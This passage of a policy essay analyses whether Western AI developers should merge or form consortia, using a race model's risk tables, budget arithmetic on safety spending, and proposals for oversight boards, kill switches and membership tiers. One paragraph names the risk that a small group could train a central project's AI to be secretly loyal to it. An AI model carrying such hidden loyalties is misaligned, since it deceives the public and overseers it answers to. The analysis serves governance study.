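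Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that a merger would reduce racing among Western developers, but perhaps not by much. Teams within one project might still compete, and governments could slow a race between separate companies by regulating them. Competition also gives developers reasons to examine each other's systems for faults, to publish safety research so they look more responsible, and perhaps to build safer products if customers can tell the difference. A single project would lose these incentives.

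### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) examines when competition leads developers to neglect safety. In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's skill is drawn at random between zero and a maximum, and each team chooses a level of precautions between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill minus its precautions, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose precautions of 0.7, there is a 30 per cent chance of disaster.

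A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus its hostility, so a hostility of 1 means that it would be no happier to see a rival succeed than to see a disaster. Each team chooses the precautions that suit it best, given what the others do. If nobody knows how skilled any team is, including their own, the result is:

risk of disaster = 1 − maximum skill ÷ (hostility × number of teams)

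The risk is zero if the maximum skill is at least as large as the figure in brackets. With five teams, a hostility of 1 and a maximum skill of 2, the risk is 1 − 2/5, or 60 per cent. The formulas are longer when teams know more, but the table shows the results of all of them for a maximum skill of 2.

| What each team knows | Five teams, hostility 1 | Five teams, hostility 0.5 | Two teams, hostility 1 | Two teams, hostility 0.5 |
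|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 60% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own skill | 67% | 44% | 33% | 19% |
| Every team's skill | 67% | 45% | 42% | 23% |

These are illustrations, not forecasts, because nobody can measure hostility or maximum skill on these scales, so the pattern matters more than the exact values. Extra teams usually raise the risk, since each has a smaller chance of winning if it is careful. More information also raises the risk in these cases, because a team that knows it is weak has reason to take risks, and a leader that can see a rival close behind has reason to cut precautions.

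Extra teams lower the risk in one situation, when each team knows only its own skill and skill matters a lot. Only weak teams gamble in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. With a maximum skill of 5 and a hostility of 0.5, the risk falls from 3 per cent with two teams to 1.3 per cent with five. If every team's skill were public, the same change would raise the risk from 10 to 22 per cent.

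Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams, and reducing hostility by building trust and sharing technology. A consortium like Sematech would not reduce the number of teams, because its members would keep competing, but they would learn more about one another and might become less hostile. For five teams in the table, halving hostility from 1 would cut the risk from 67 to 45 per cent, even if every team knew all the others' skills. If hostility stayed at 1, the risk would stay at 67 per cent.

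Merging Western developers into one project could have the reverse problem, leaving fewer teams but making them more hostile. If an American and a Chinese project with a hostility of 1 replaced five companies with a hostility of 0.5, the risk would fall only from 45 to 42 per cent, assuming all the teams knew one another's skill. Spies and public tests probably give countries a fairly good idea of one another's skill, so most of the benefit of merging would depend on relations between the two governments.

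The model may also make mergers look safer than they are, because it assumes that any team can be perfectly safe if it accepts going more slowly. A single team with no rivals would therefore always choose complete safety. In reality, nobody may know how to make a very capable system safe, so a project under no pressure could still cause a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues also leave out how soon the winner finishes, so their results cannot show whether a joint body would speed up capability.

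### How pooling could speed up capability more

The Intelsat proposal would deliberately speed up AI capabilities. Forethought wants the project to fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than developers would otherwise attempt. If training compute keeps growing about fivefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, a threefold increase would put the project about eight months ahead of the trend, and a tenfold increase about 17 months. By the same kind of calculation, today's public compute programmes bring the frontier forward by about three days.

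Forethought accepts earlier AGI in return for more control over its development, including the ability to pause. The trade would make sense if rivals did not respond. A project with an eight-month lead could stop for several months to test its systems and still be ahead. But if China also tripled its training runs, the lead would disappear and both countries would reach dangerous capabilities eight months sooner. The same thing happened on a smaller scale in chips, where manufacturers could not agree to slow down after moving to a two-year cycle.

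According to Forethought's 2024 essay, China might respond by centralising its own developers, trying harder to steal American models, or blockading Taiwan, the home of TSMC. Pausing an American project would also be politically harder if leaders had justified it by the need to beat China. Rendall and colleagues think that China does not yet seem bent on racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. If they are right, a Manhattan Project could start such a race. They also warn that a race could provoke a war, because neither side could measure the other's AI capability the way it can count missiles.

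Forethought worried most about concentrated power. A single project would have no comparable Western competitor with the expertise to expose its mistakes, and no competitor to force it to sell its best systems. It would work closely with the government, and a small group could more easily train the project's AI to be secretly loyal to that group. The government could require the project to let other companies adapt and sell its models, but could later drop the requirement. Forethought concluded that a single project was "probably net bad", though it was very unsure and thought how either arrangement was designed mattered more than the number of projects.

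The Intelsat proposal partly answers this objection by dividing control among several countries. That may be why Forethought tentatively favoured it a little over a year later. The proposal would still leave one body in charge of the most capable AI systems, and the United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes.

### What a developer does with the savings

Even a modest consortium could shift the balance between capability and safety research, because a developer can spend the money it saves by pooling research on more of either. Suppose a developer spends 100 on capability research and 3 on safety research. Joining a consortium lets it do the same work for 10 less, and it spends the 10 on more research. In the table, all work is valued at its cost before the consortium, so the total rises from 103 to 113.

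| Part of the saving spent on safety | Capability research | Safety research | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before joining | 100 | 3 | 2.9% |
| 0 | 110 | 3 | 2.7% |
| 0.29 | 109.71 | 3.29 | 2.9% |
| 1 | 109 | 4 | 3.5% |
| 5 | 105 | 8 | 7.1% |

The developer breaks even if it divides the saving in the same proportion as its existing budget, with 3/103, or about 2.9 per cent, going to safety. This is a very low bar. Spending a tenth of the saving on safety would raise safety research by a third and capability research by only 9 per cent.

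But passing the break-even point may not be enough. If every 10 extra units of capability research required one more unit of safety research, the developer would need to put about 0.9 of its saving into safety, three times the break-even amount. Nobody knows how much safety research each unit of capability research requires, and the amount could well rise as systems become more capable.

A developer has a commercial reason to fall below even the break-even point, because its safety research also benefits its rivals, while a more capable system earns it money. The chip record suggests that firms do not always reinvest their savings, since Sematech members' total research spending seems to have fallen modestly. AI developers would probably reinvest more, because they are competing hard and can always use more computing power.

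Outsiders might not notice the shift. A developer that put all its savings into capability would still report spending 100 on capability and 3 on safety, even though its 100 now paid for work that used to cost 110. A government that checked only spending would see no change. It would have to ask the developer how much it had saved and where the money went.

### Reserving part of the budget

If a member put its whole saving of 10 into capability, safety research would have to rise from 3 to 3.3 to keep pace. The joint body could fund the extra 0.3 itself. If it spent 2 per member, and the saving already reflected its capability research, it would have to reserve 15 per cent of its budget for safety. A smaller budget would require a larger share, and a body that spent only 0.3 per member would have to spend all of it on safety.

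Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025) propose in *Building CERN for AI* that at least 25 per cent of spending on computing and staff be reserved for "foundational" research. They fear that money would otherwise go to quick results and immediate applications. In the example, a quarter of the body's budget would be 0.5 per member, above the 0.3 needed.

However, the definition of foundational research is loose. It covers interpretability (working out how a model reaches its answers) and designs with mathematical limits on what a system can do, but also more reliable reasoning, which would make models more useful to customers. If only half of the reserved money went to AI safety, each member's share would be 0.25 and safety would fall slightly behind. The founding law should therefore define what counts and have someone outside the body check it.

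If computing and staff took nearly all of the €30 billion, the reserve would still come to about €2.5 billion a year, more than 30 times the British AI Security Institute's budget in 2025/26. Even if it were poorly defined, a quarter of a CERN for AI would change independent safety research far more than any existing public programme.

### Who can say no

Funding safety research does not give anyone the power to stop a dangerous training run. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that Congress create a board of technical experts. The project would need the board's approval before training new models or giving existing ones wider permissions, and could not legally overrule it. A separate team would estimate the risk of catastrophe at each checkpoint, so that the people managing the risk would not be assessing their own work.

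Petropoulos and colleagues propose two expert boards, one to audit the institution's direction and one to advise on larger models and their release. Representatives of the member governments would have the final say, with votes partly weighted by investment. Petropoulos and colleagues prefer to put politicians openly in charge because governments would otherwise seek influence behind the scenes. But those governments would be investing largely to make their economies more competitive. Like the companies on Sematech's board, they could listen to advice about safety and then spend the money on other things.

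The Intelsat proposal gives smaller members a veto over only some decisions. Releasing a model's weights, deploying it or setting the values it should follow would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. The United States could decide most other matters alone. Forethought's list of major decisions does not mention the safety budget, so a country that wanted more safety research could block a model's release but might not get the research needed to make it safe.

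Forethought would back these votes with physical controls. Each founding country's leaders could shut down the project's data centres with a kill switch, and each founder would hold part of the encrypted model weights. These controls would be harder to remove than a contract clause, but a kill switch is a drastic way to settle an argument about testing. Letting the board withhold computing time for the next training run would be more practical.

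The board also needs money that members cannot easily withdraw. Helwig and Ebrahimi, in *Reforming the National Semiconductor Technology Center*, credit imec's independence to its first decade, when the Flemish government supplied over half its funding. They warned that an American chip centre dependent on membership fees would become a research service for industry. Frazier's consortium would rely on private capital and close once it had finished its mission. That might keep it efficient, but its members would have little reason to fund safety work that brought them no return. Public money can also be withdrawn, as when the Commerce Department cancelled the chip centre's award in its first year. An endowment paid in at the start would protect a safety board better than yearly grants from either source.

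### Who may join

Open membership would help safety research reach the small developers that a large entry fee would exclude, and it would let outsiders check the results. Open membership is riskier for capability research, because a method that makes AI much more powerful would spread just as widely. Petropoulos and colleagues suggest tiers of membership to protect sensitive technology. A joint body could use the tiers to restrict its most powerful models while publishing its safety tests, whereas Sematech held equipment back from non-members for a year.

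Some joint AI bodies would not need to pool the research that makes AI more capable. One is the consortium that the US government's AI Safety Institute launched in 2024 with more than 200 members, according to NIST. Another is the Shared AI Findings Exchange, which an alliance of more than 100 technology companies and other organisations proposed in 2026 to collect and analyse reports of security incidents involving AI, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Its members would have to share information within fixed deadlines, such as 72 hours for notifying customers.

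A consortium limited to safety would also free much less money for members to divert. Suppose pooling safety work saved the developer 1 of the 3 it spends on safety. If it moved that money to capability research, it would keep as much effective safety research as before, and its capability research would rise by only 1 per cent. Pooling capability research, by comparison, could raise capability by 10 per cent. Even if the safety consortium replaced all the developer's safety work, it could free at most 3.

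Research that advances both safety and capabilities is harder to judge. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* argues that a joint project should limit only the most dangerous capabilities and speed up useful ones. Forethought considers AI that can do AI research especially dangerous, and would encourage AI that improves forecasting or ethical reasoning, but it is unsure whether developers can separate the two. A general improvement in reasoning would probably help with both, so a consortium should begin with tests, incident reports and methods for controlling AI systems, which advance capabilities less.
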